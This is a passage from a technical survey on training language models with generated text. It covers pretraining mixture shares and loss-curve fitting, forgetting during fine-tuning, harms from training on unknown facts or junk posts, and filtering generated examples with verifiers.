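Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. They mixed generated text with unfiltered web text and measured the loss on human-written English, including books, research papers and Wikipedia articles. These are the results for models with a billion parameters, compared with training on web text alone:

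| Generated text | 100% generated | 67% generated | 33% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pages | No better | Better | Better, by about as much |
| Textbook-style | Clearly worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

At large token budgets, training on a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. The baseline was unfiltered, which probably exaggerates the speedup, because rewriting a messy page as clear prose has some of the same effect as quality filtering.

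Larger models benefited less from generated text. With training fixed at 50 billion tokens, a 67% share of rewrites became slightly worse than a 33% share as models grew. The advantage of a 33% share of textbooks over web text also shrank.

To find the best shares more precisely, the researchers trained about 400 further models with 200 million to 1 billion parameters:

| Generated text | Best share, small models and budgets | Best share, larger models and budgets |
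|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style rewrites | About 30% | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | About 50% | About 30% |
| Textbook-style | Below 5% | Higher, but generally below the share for rewrites |

The 30% figure is less exact than it looks. The researchers tested ten proportions, including 20% and 50% but none in between, so they presumably arrived at 30% by interpolation.

The fitted curves also suggest that nearly every mixture would eventually reach a lower loss than web text alone. The theoretical error floor in the previous section doesn't rule this out, because that theory assumes that the real data come from the target distribution. Here the web text is itself out-of-distribution, since raw web pages differ from the books and papers in these tests.

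### Generator size and word frequencies

A larger generator did not necessarily write better training text. Kang and colleagues had 3B, 8B and 70B Llama 3 models rewrite the same pages, then trained a 1B model on mixtures with up to 20% rewrites. The 8B model's rewrites gave a lower loss than the 3B model's. The 70B model's rewrites were no better than the 8B model's when written as questions and answers, and consistently worse when written as encyclopedia-style articles.

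In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau, but it started at about a billion parameters. Variety may matter more than accuracy. When prompted for maths problems, one generator, Qwen 3, began 76% of its outputs with the same ten characters. SmolLM2 varied its openings much more and produced better training data, although only 57% of its equations were correct, against 79% for Qwen 3. SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting tasks, which probably also helped.

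A team cannot reliably choose a mixture by comparing its token frequencies with those of the test data. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, plain web text was closest to the test data by this measure, yet mixtures with about 30% rewrites gave a lower loss.

Word frequencies are more useful for comparing human-written collections. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) trained models on four web collections and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, models did better when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to those in the benchmark. Selecting documents to match the word frequencies of seven tasks raised accuracy on those tasks but gave no consistent gain on four others. Matching word frequencies can therefore tailor a model to a known test without making it better in general.

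### Fitting a loss curve

A team can estimate the best share for its own data from small training runs:

1. Choose test text that resembles the intended use, and add a separate test of factual recall.
2. Train small models at several shares, such as 0%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 80%. For each share, use at least four model sizes and four token budgets.
3. Fit a loss curve to each share, leaving out the largest models.
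4. Predict the loss of the models left out. If the errors are as large as the differences between shares, the curves cannot identify the best one.
5. Use the curves to choose a share for the intended model, then train with that share and its closest rivals at the largest affordable size.

Kang and colleagues use the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as training lengthens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. The team estimates A, α, B, β and E from its runs.

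All five numbers can vary with the mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes simpler formulas in which the mixture changes only E, so the best mixture is the same at every scale.

 The survey contrasts these with formulas in which the first two terms change as well, so that the best share can depend on scale. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that changing the training text shifted all five numbers. They published these values for question-and-answer rewrites mixed with web text:

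| Share of rewrites | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,367 | 0.38 | 4,202 | 0.321 | 1.42 |
| 33% | 5,445 | 0.41 | 4,791 | 0.341 | 1.41 |
| 67% | 14,201 | 0.48 | 4,194 | 0.337 | 1.53 |
| 100% | 14,378 | 0.47 | 1,586 | 0.291 | 1.43 |

Take their "1B" model, which has 1.32 billion parameters in all. After 200 billion tokens of web text, the formula gives a loss of 1.15 + 0.99 + 1.42, or 3.56. With one third rewrites, the first term is 0.99 and E is 1.41, so the second term has to fall to 1.16 to give the same loss. It does so after about 40 billion tokens, a fifth as many. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

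| Tokens of web text | Loss | Tokens of the 33% mixture for the same loss | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 5.16 | 3.2 billion | 3.2 times |
| 200 billion | 3.56 | 40 billion | 5.0 times |
| 1 trillion | 3.16 | 138 billion | 7.2 times |

This agrees with the reported speed-up of 5 to 10 times at large budgets, but the calculation is rough. The published values of α are rounded to two decimal places, which alone could put the middle figure anywhere from about 2.6 to 8.4.

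The speed-up also excludes the compute used for rewriting. By the estimate in the first section, a 7-billion-parameter generator needs about 28 billion operations per rewritten token, while training this model takes about 8 billion per token. When the compute for rewriting 13 billion tokens is included, the mixture needs a bit less than half the compute of web text alone, instead of a fifth.

### Checking the curve at a larger size

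The same formula can compare all four shares, here for the small model and for one the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

| Share of rewrites | Predicted loss, 1.32 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Predicted loss, 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.81 | 1.80 |
| 33% | 3.25 | 1.66 |
| 67% | 2.95 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 3.17 | 1.71 |

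The formula predicts that 67% generated text works better for the small model and 33% for the large one. Neither prediction is safe to use without a check. Kang and colleagues found little difference between 33% and 67% in models with a billion parameters, and no clear advantage for training on rewrites alone over web text. Rounding errors are too small to explain these discrepancies. The two studies used the same kinds of text, so the cause may be how the formula was fitted or differences between their test sets.

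For the large model, the 33% share is better by 0.06 only because its E is 0.12 lower, and E is hard to estimate from small runs. Ardalani and colleagues fitted the formula to 299 pairs of training and test sets and got an implausible E, close to zero, for 59% of them. The figure was 82% for pairs with fewer than 30 training runs and 26% for pairs with more than 45. A team with few runs should therefore extrapolate the curves only to models somewhat larger than those it has trained.

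The curves can be very accurate when extrapolated over short distances. Kang and colleagues fitted theirs to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%, or about 0.01 at a loss of 3. Other studies extrapolate further. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) uses models with 122 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, to choose mixtures for models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) trains a larger model on the predicted best mixture and compares its benchmark scores with those of models trained on mixtures chosen in other ways.

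*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) measures the waste from choosing the wrong mixture as the fraction of training tokens that the best mixture would have saved. In the worked example, if the 33% mixture were the best available, a team that trained on 200 billion tokens of web text would have wasted 80% of them.

### Why some teams use more generated text

Niklaus and colleagues found higher shares useful. They rewrote web pages as maths problems, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and tutorials, and mixed the results with high-quality web text. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks:

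| Share of rewrites | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8 |
| 10% | 15.1 |
| 30% | 15.8 |
| 50% | 16.4 |
| 60% | 16.8 |
| 80% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 16.7 |

The peak lies between 60% and 80%, but the differences above 50% are about as small as the variation between training runs. The first 10% of rewrites brings two thirds of the total gain. This may be because the rewrites, like the benchmarks, contain many questions with answers, so the model can learn the format from even a few. Niklaus and colleagues warn that matching a benchmark in this way is different from being better training data in general. For instance, rewriting pages as tables greatly improved scores on a reading-comprehension test but lowered them on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Learning a benchmark's format doesn't lower the loss on books and papers, which may be why that loss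 was lowest at a share nearer 30%.

The best proportion also depends on what the generated text replaces. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, it replaced further repetitions of a limited body of real text. With 200 billion training tokens, most question-answering scores peaked at about 75 billion synthetic tokens, or 37.5%, while the loss on ordinary text kept improving beyond that. *Continually self-improving AI* reports that the best share in longer runs rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. Those runs tried very few shares, so the percentages are rough. Kang and colleagues found the opposite trend, but in their experiments the generated text replaced fresh web text.

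Commercial developers use generated text on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the model's training data, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. If all 8 trillion went into the 20-trillion-token collection once, they made up about 40% of it. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens from that collection. This shows that a large share of generated text is workable, but not that it was the best choice.

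DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that its rewrites beat the strongest earlier synthetic dataset by 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points at three model sizes. This result supports careful rewriting but is little help in choosing the proportion of generated text.

### Weaker factual recall

An average score can hide a loss of factual knowledge. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) compares two experimental 13-billion-parameter models, trained without ordinary web text, with an earlier model trained on web and synthetic text. The first, trained on synthetic text that included no rewritten web pages, scored 4.9 points higher than the earlier model on a maths benchmark but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The second, with rewritten web pages as half its data, scored only 7.7 points lower on TriviaQA, as one would expect if rewrites preserve more facts.

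The developers then used models with 7 billion parameters to test different mixtures for three quarters of the training tokens. The changes in score are relative to the mixture they finally chose:

| Main sources | TriviaQA | Maths | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −3.0 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Synthetic and web rewrites | −3.7 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Synthetic and filtered web text | +6.9 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
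| All three equally | +3.3 | −5.4 | −2.2 |

The final mixture was 40% synthetic text, 15% web rewrites and 15% web text, and the rest was code, books and academic papers. The mixture in the first row had the highest average, but the developers accepted a slightly lower one to keep more factual knowledge.

Niklaus and colleagues also found weak recall in models trained only on textbook-style text. Training on Cosmopedia, an open dataset of this kind, gave a TriviaQA score of 2.3, compared with 13.8 for the filtered web collection DCLM. Mixing rewrites with web text avoided this problem, and mixtures using rewrites by SmolLM2 scored 16.8 on average.

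*It's All Training* (2026) tries to make fully synthetic pretraining more factual by tying everything the model should memorise to a real Wikipedia passage. It tests precision, the proportion of a model's factual claims that are correct. A model can have high precision while recalling few facts, so recall needs a separate test. Training on SYNTH, the dataset behind this approach, gave a TriviaQA score of only 6.1 in the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues.

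## Fine-tuning a trained model on generated or unfamiliar examples

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a few thousand examples of one task. Unlike pretraining, it can weaken skills the model already has. If an estate agency fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about flats, the model may become worse at following instructions or writing code. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured an average fall of 33.2 percentage points in general skills.

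In earlier sections, "out-of-distribution" described examples unlike the cases the model will face in use. In research on fine-tuning, the term often means text that the model itself would be unlikely to produce. An example can be out-of-distribution in only one of these senses. For instance, an expert's answer to a typical customer's question comes from the target distribution, but the model may give its wording a very low probability.

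### Why unlikely text forces larger changes

Suppose the agency's model answers a certain question in one of three ways:

| Answer | Before training | After training on its own correct answers | After training on an expert's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the model's usual wording | 40% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Correct, in the expert's wording | 1% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Wrong | 59% | 0% | 0% |

In the third column, the agency samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Both trained models are always right, but the one trained on the expert's answers has changed far more. This change is usually measured by the KL divergence, which here is the average logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has grown. The model's own correct answers become 1/0.41 times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/0.41), or 0.89. The expert's wording becomes 100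 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that of all distributions that are always right, the one left after discarding the model's wrong answers has the smallest divergence from the original model.

A large change on one task can damage performance on others because the same parameters produce all the model's answers. Adjusting them to favour the expert's wording may also change how the model writes code. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly how a large divergence on a new task disrupts older skills.

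### Training on the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce fixed answers, usually written by people or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers throughout training, and those that score well become more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues used each method to train dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left older ones almost unchanged. Whenever supervised fine-tuning brought similar gains, it also weakened older skills, most of all in mathematics.

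To look for the cause, they used a small network that could classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, then tested it on clothes again. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71%. (These figures average over the original model's answers. Averaging over the new model's answers, as in the example above, explained 93% in the small network.)

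Reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, can penalise wrong answers, but its use of the model's own answers seems to be what protects older skills. A version without penalties caused about as little forgetting as the standard one, while a method that penalised wrong answers from another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Fixed answers can also protect older skills, so using the model's own answers isn't strictly necessary. A network trained on the correct digit labels calculated to be closest to its existing predictions forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

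Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in larger models. Their supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and new task | Fixed answers: new task | Fixed answers: other tasks | Reinforcement learning: new task | Reinforcement learning: other tasks |
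|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

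Training a model on answers it had generated once, before training began, did not prevent forgetting. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions dropped 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned from its own initial answers, and 28.9 points when it learned from a larger model's answers. Generating fresh answers before each pass through the data reduced the drop to little or nothing. A likely reason is that a fixed set keeps pushing the model towards the same answers after it has already learned the task.

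Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 (which explains about 27% of the variation). In their simulations, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

Teams that have only fixed answers can skip the tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which takes less compute than generating new answers. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that this reduced forgetting about as much as replacing the answers with generated ones. It seems better suited to teaching a skill than new facts, because the skipped tokens may include the facts.

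### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many teams lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use an expert's answers in a different way:

1. The model, as the student, receives a question and writes an answer.
2. A copy of the model, as the teacher, receives the same question along with the expert's answer. It calculates how likely each possible next token is at every point in the student's answer.
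3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats.

The teacher can use the expert's content while keeping much of the model's usual wording. On the tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the examples and the teacher solved all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert's answers.

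These are the results for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on six tests of older skills was 65.5% before training:

| New task | New-task accuracy before | Fixed answers: new task | Fixed answers: older skills | Self-distillation: new task | Self-distillation: older skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
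| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

An average across skills can hide a much larger loss in one of them. After supervised fine-tuning on chemistry, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 35.3%.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, because the model was too weak to make good use of the expert's answers when it acted as the teacher. Students also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had received no text.

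### Objections about settings, teachers and sequences of tasks

Those comparisons used the settings that gave each method its best score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that choosing settings this way causes much of the forgetting. When they repeated the tool-use experiment with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on older skills.

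They next chose the settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the change in older skills, again using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model:

| New task | Fixed answers: gain | Fixed answers: loss of older skills | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss of older skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
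| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation kept a clear advantage only on the bar exam. But it was less sensitive to the learning rate, so a team that can't do much tuning may still prefer it.

The objection is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs across many settings, though in a smaller model. Chen and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate when training on the model's own initial answers reduced both the forgetting and the gain. But Joshi and colleagues, working with Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, found settings that matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss elsewhere. So training on fixed answers does not always cause serious forgetting, but avoiding it takes more careful tuning.

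Training a model on its own answers can still cause forgetting if the teacher is poorly chosen. In *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), student models wrote answers to mathematics problems and learned from a teacher model's probabilities. The teachers included larger models and copies of the student's original model that had already trained on mathematics. A Qwen3 student with 8 billion parameters gained 14.2 points in mathematics and 0.8 on other tasks when its teacher was a copy trained by reinforcement learning. When the teacher was a copy trained on fixed answers, the student gained 13.0 points in mathematics but lost 4.1 on other tasks, more than the 2.8 that the teacher itself had lost.

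Damage can also build up over several tasks. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's answers. In training on one coding task, this method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues instead trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a fixed teacher, the self-distilled model's score on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4%, then fell to 34.4% by the end of the sequence. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. With a rapidly updated teacher, the model collapsed after the third task. The model trained with GRPO improved more slowly at first but finished above the original model in every category.

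Whichever method a team uses, it needs to test the model's older skills while choosing settings. Joshi and colleagues could not detect severe forgetting from the training loss or from how far the parameters had moved. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same settings as their full set of nine. At least some tests should require the model to write its own answers, because multiple-choice scores fell much less than scores on those tests.

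They also suggest a quick search that starts with a small batch, then lowers the learning rate if older skills fall by more than 2 points and raises it otherwise. This took four trials per task instead of 21. It found equally good settings for chemistry and tool use, and slightly worse ones for the bar exam. Saving copies of the model during training is also useful, since later repair may be incomplete. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning recovered some of the ability lost in supervised fine-tuning but generally did not surpass the best earlier copy.

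### Facts the model did not know

Fine-tuning on correct facts can make a model give more false answers if the facts are new to it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2, a Google language model, and short questions about people, places and works. They sampled 170 answers to each question from the original model and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

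The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the set, and the unknown facts had done clear harm:

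| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Known less reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The test questions did not repeat the training facts, so the last two columns measure whether the model could still recall what it knew before fine-tuning. Training only on unknown facts for 50 passes made it get nearly half of these questions wrong. Training on the natural mixture did much less damage.

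Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these results:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. If half the facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. If it also learns the unknown half, its score should fall to about 36.4%. A team can avoid most of the harm by stopping training when validation accuracy peaks, or by removing facts the model never gets right.

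Later studies have looked for the reason. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), previous work found that when a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to give the answer it learned even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned that an architect was born in Leeds might start giving "Leeds" as other people's birthplace.

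Fine-tuning can still teach new facts if the training material is suitable. Shenfeld and colleagues used articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have read in pretraining, and generated question-and-answer text about five times as long as the articles. They then asked direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year:

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
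|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Giving the model the right article with each question | 91% | 100% |

These scores measure how well the model learned the new facts, so they don't contradict Gekhman and colleagues' finding about older ones. When a team can reliably find the right document for each question, giving the model that document along with the question avoids any risk of forgetting.

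### Low-quality social-media posts

Continued training on poor text can damage a model even without false facts or a new task. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four language models further on junk posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk in two ways, as short, very popular posts and as posts with sensational or superficial content. The control models trained on the same number of tokens from other Twitter posts, with the same procedure, so neither extra training nor Twitter's general style can explain why the models trained on junk did worse.

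Under the popularity definition, raising the share of junk from 0% to 100% lowered the score on a science reasoning test from 74.9% to 57.2%. A test of finding information in long texts fell from 84.4% to 52.3%. The models increasingly skipped steps in their reasoning. Further training on instructions and clean text restored only part of the lost performance.

### Replacing human examples with generated ones

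Teams also use generated examples to reduce human labelling. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested how much human work these examples could replace, using four datasets for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. They used GPT-3.5 to write new claims or questions, with answers, from the same texts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of fixed size and tested it on human-written examples.

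Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did much more harm. In sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones (2.5%) reliably gave better results than using generated examples alone. The pattern held with a different fine-tuned model and when GPT-4 wrote the examples.

The generated questions were longer than the human ones, and the generated examples copied more wording from the texts. Human annotators tended to ask about the beginning of a text. A few human examples may be enough to teach a model the annotators' habits, which help on a test set written by the same kind of annotators. Ashok and May acknowledge that their test and human training examples came from the same source. A team whose users ask different kinds of questions should therefore collect its human examples from those users.

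They also estimated how many generated examples would match the benefit of adding 200 human ones. For WANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the estimate was over 17,000, or about 85 generated examples for each human one. At that ratio, human labelling would be cheaper unless a human example cost more than about 85 times as much as a generated one. For a dataset of questions about fairy tales, the estimate was 200,000.

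Such estimates are rough because accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of generated examples. If doubling the generated set adds one point of accuracy, a one-point error in measuring the benefit of human examples doubles or halves the estimated number of generated examples needed to match it.

### A test for shortcuts

Generated examples might also strengthen a shortcut that the model already uses. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The tenant was sued by the landlord" and the second is "The tenant sued the landlord". The HANS test set contains many such cases, so models that rely on word overlap do badly on it.

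Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected generated examples to raise scores on MultiNLI, an ordinary test, but lower them on HANS. They fine-tuned one Llama 2 model on MultiNLI's training data to write new examples. They then took six classifiers, trained on between zero and 392,000 real examples, and trained each further on up to 73,080 generated ones.

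Only the classifier first trained on 20,000 real examples clearly showed the expected pattern. The one first trained on 392,000 also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of generated data. Adding more real examples usually gave better HANS results than adding generated ones, but the generated data did not consistently strengthen the shortcut.

As a check, Zhang and Pavlick selected only generated examples for which the shortcut gave the right answer. Accuracy on the HANS cases where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero, which showed that the test could detect the harm they had expected.

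The ordinary generated set may have done less damage because the shortcut was only slightly more reliable in it than in the real data. By their counts, complete word overlap was more than twice as common in the generated examples as in the real ones, but among pairs with complete overlap, the second sentence followed from the first in 92% of generated examples and 90% of real ones. A team that knows of a shortcut can make the same comparison before training, and can add examples where the shortcut fails if it works too often in the generated data.

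## Checking and filtering generated examples

Generators can produce far more examples than a team needs, so the team can check them with a verifier and train only on those that pass. A verifier's value depends on which mistakes it detects and how many good examples it rejects.

### What verifiers can and cannot detect

| Verifier | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Crashes, and wrong outputs on the tests | Faults that no test triggers |
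| Proof checker | Any invalid step in a formal proof | A theorem that doesn't express the intended claim |
| Known final answer | Wrong answers | Wrong steps that reach the right answer |
| Agreement among samples | Scattered mistakes | Mistakes that most samples share |
| Judging model | Many faults in almost any kind of text | Mistakes it would make itself |
| People | Faults that need context or expertise | Faults outside their expertise, or that they are too tired to notice |

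Tests for code catch only the errors that their cases cover. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) checks generated tests by running them on programs known to be wrong and counting how many of those programs pass. It repeats the count after removing tests that often time out, because removing a test may let more wrong programs pass.

A team without an answer key can sample several answers to each question and keep them only when they all match. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If the team samples three answers, about 91% of the matches are right. But if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, about two thirds of the matches are wrong. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) applies the same idea to individual steps, keeping those that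 appear in many of the model's solutions.

Judging an example is easier for a model that is given the correct answer. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) gives a fairly small model a question about an image, the correct answer and a generated line of reasoning, and has it judge whether the reasoning supports the answer.

### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong:

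| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept set that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 100% | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| 90% | 80% | 720 | 160 | 18.2% |
| 45% | 15% | 360 | 30 | 7.7% |

A verifier affects the quality of the kept set only through the ratio of its pass rates for right and wrong answers. The verifier in the third row makes most of the same mistakes as the generator, so it hardly improves the data. The one in the last row is stricter than the one in the second, but it lowers both pass rates by the same proportion, so the team loses half its data with no gain in quality.

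To measure both rates, people need to check a random sample of the generated answers, including ones that the verifier rejects. If they check 1,000 answers, find 200 wrong, and see that the verifier passed 30% of those, that pass rate could be off by about 6 percentage points. Between about 6% and 9% of the kept answers would then be wrong.

### When filtered data are good enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a condition for training successfully on filtered data. The inputs come from the target distribution and belong to two classes, and a generator labels them. A share p of the labels is wrong. The verifier passes a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ, and a linear classifier trains on whatever passes. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on whether p is below or above a breakdown point:

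p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The breakdown point, p*, is the error rate at which half of the kept labels are wrong. The classifier agrees with the best possible one on every input when the error rate is below p*, and always gives the opposite answer when it is above. The breakdown point is 50% with no filter, 75% for the verifier in the second row of the table, 53% for the one in the third, and 100% for a perfect verifier.

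These overall rates can hide a systematic error. Suppose that 50 of the estate agency's 200 wrong labels are on "full of potential" flats that need work. A second model that also takes the phrase as praise passes all 50, but only 10 of the other 150 wrong labels. Its pass rate for wrong labels is 30%, so p* is a comfortable 75%, yet all 50 flats still have the wrong label after filtering.

A verifier can also add information that a team's own data lack, whereas new examples from a generator trained only on those data add none. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a verifier for linear regression that accepts an example if the answer is close enough to its own prediction. Filtering lowers the variance of the new estimate but biases it towards the verifier's predictions. In simulations with 100 real and 800 synthetic examples,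 one round of filtering and retraining beat using the real data alone when those predictions were nearly right, and did worse when they were far off.

### Experiments with eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on predicting the eigenvalues of small matrices, which standard software can compute. The generator had trained on 200,000 correct examples, and its answers were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. It could often produce a good answer but not identify it. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate for only 19.2%.

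New models trained on up to 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Other verifiers passed every accurate answer and a fixed proportion of inaccurate ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, where the verifier passed 54% of inaccurate answers.

Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but that error rate was about 80%. At the crossing point, about 68% of the kept answers were still wrong. The theory is probably too pessimistic here because it allows only one wrong answer per input. Eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, so the errors partly cancel.

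In one study of news summaries, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then used it to summarise every article. A new model trained on the eighth of the generated summaries that best matched the human ones scored higher than a model trained on all the human summaries. The score measured how many words a model's output shared with human summaries. This result shows how much perfect selection could achieve, but selecting this way requires a human summary of every article.

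After fine-tuning, Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama 2, but selecting the summaries to which Llama 3 gave the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama 2 selected better from its own output, perhaps because it favoured summaries that were easy to learn. The measured values of p* matched this order. Because a model that writes well may still select badly, a team should measure a verifier's pass rates on the actual generator's output.

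### Adding shift in the inputs

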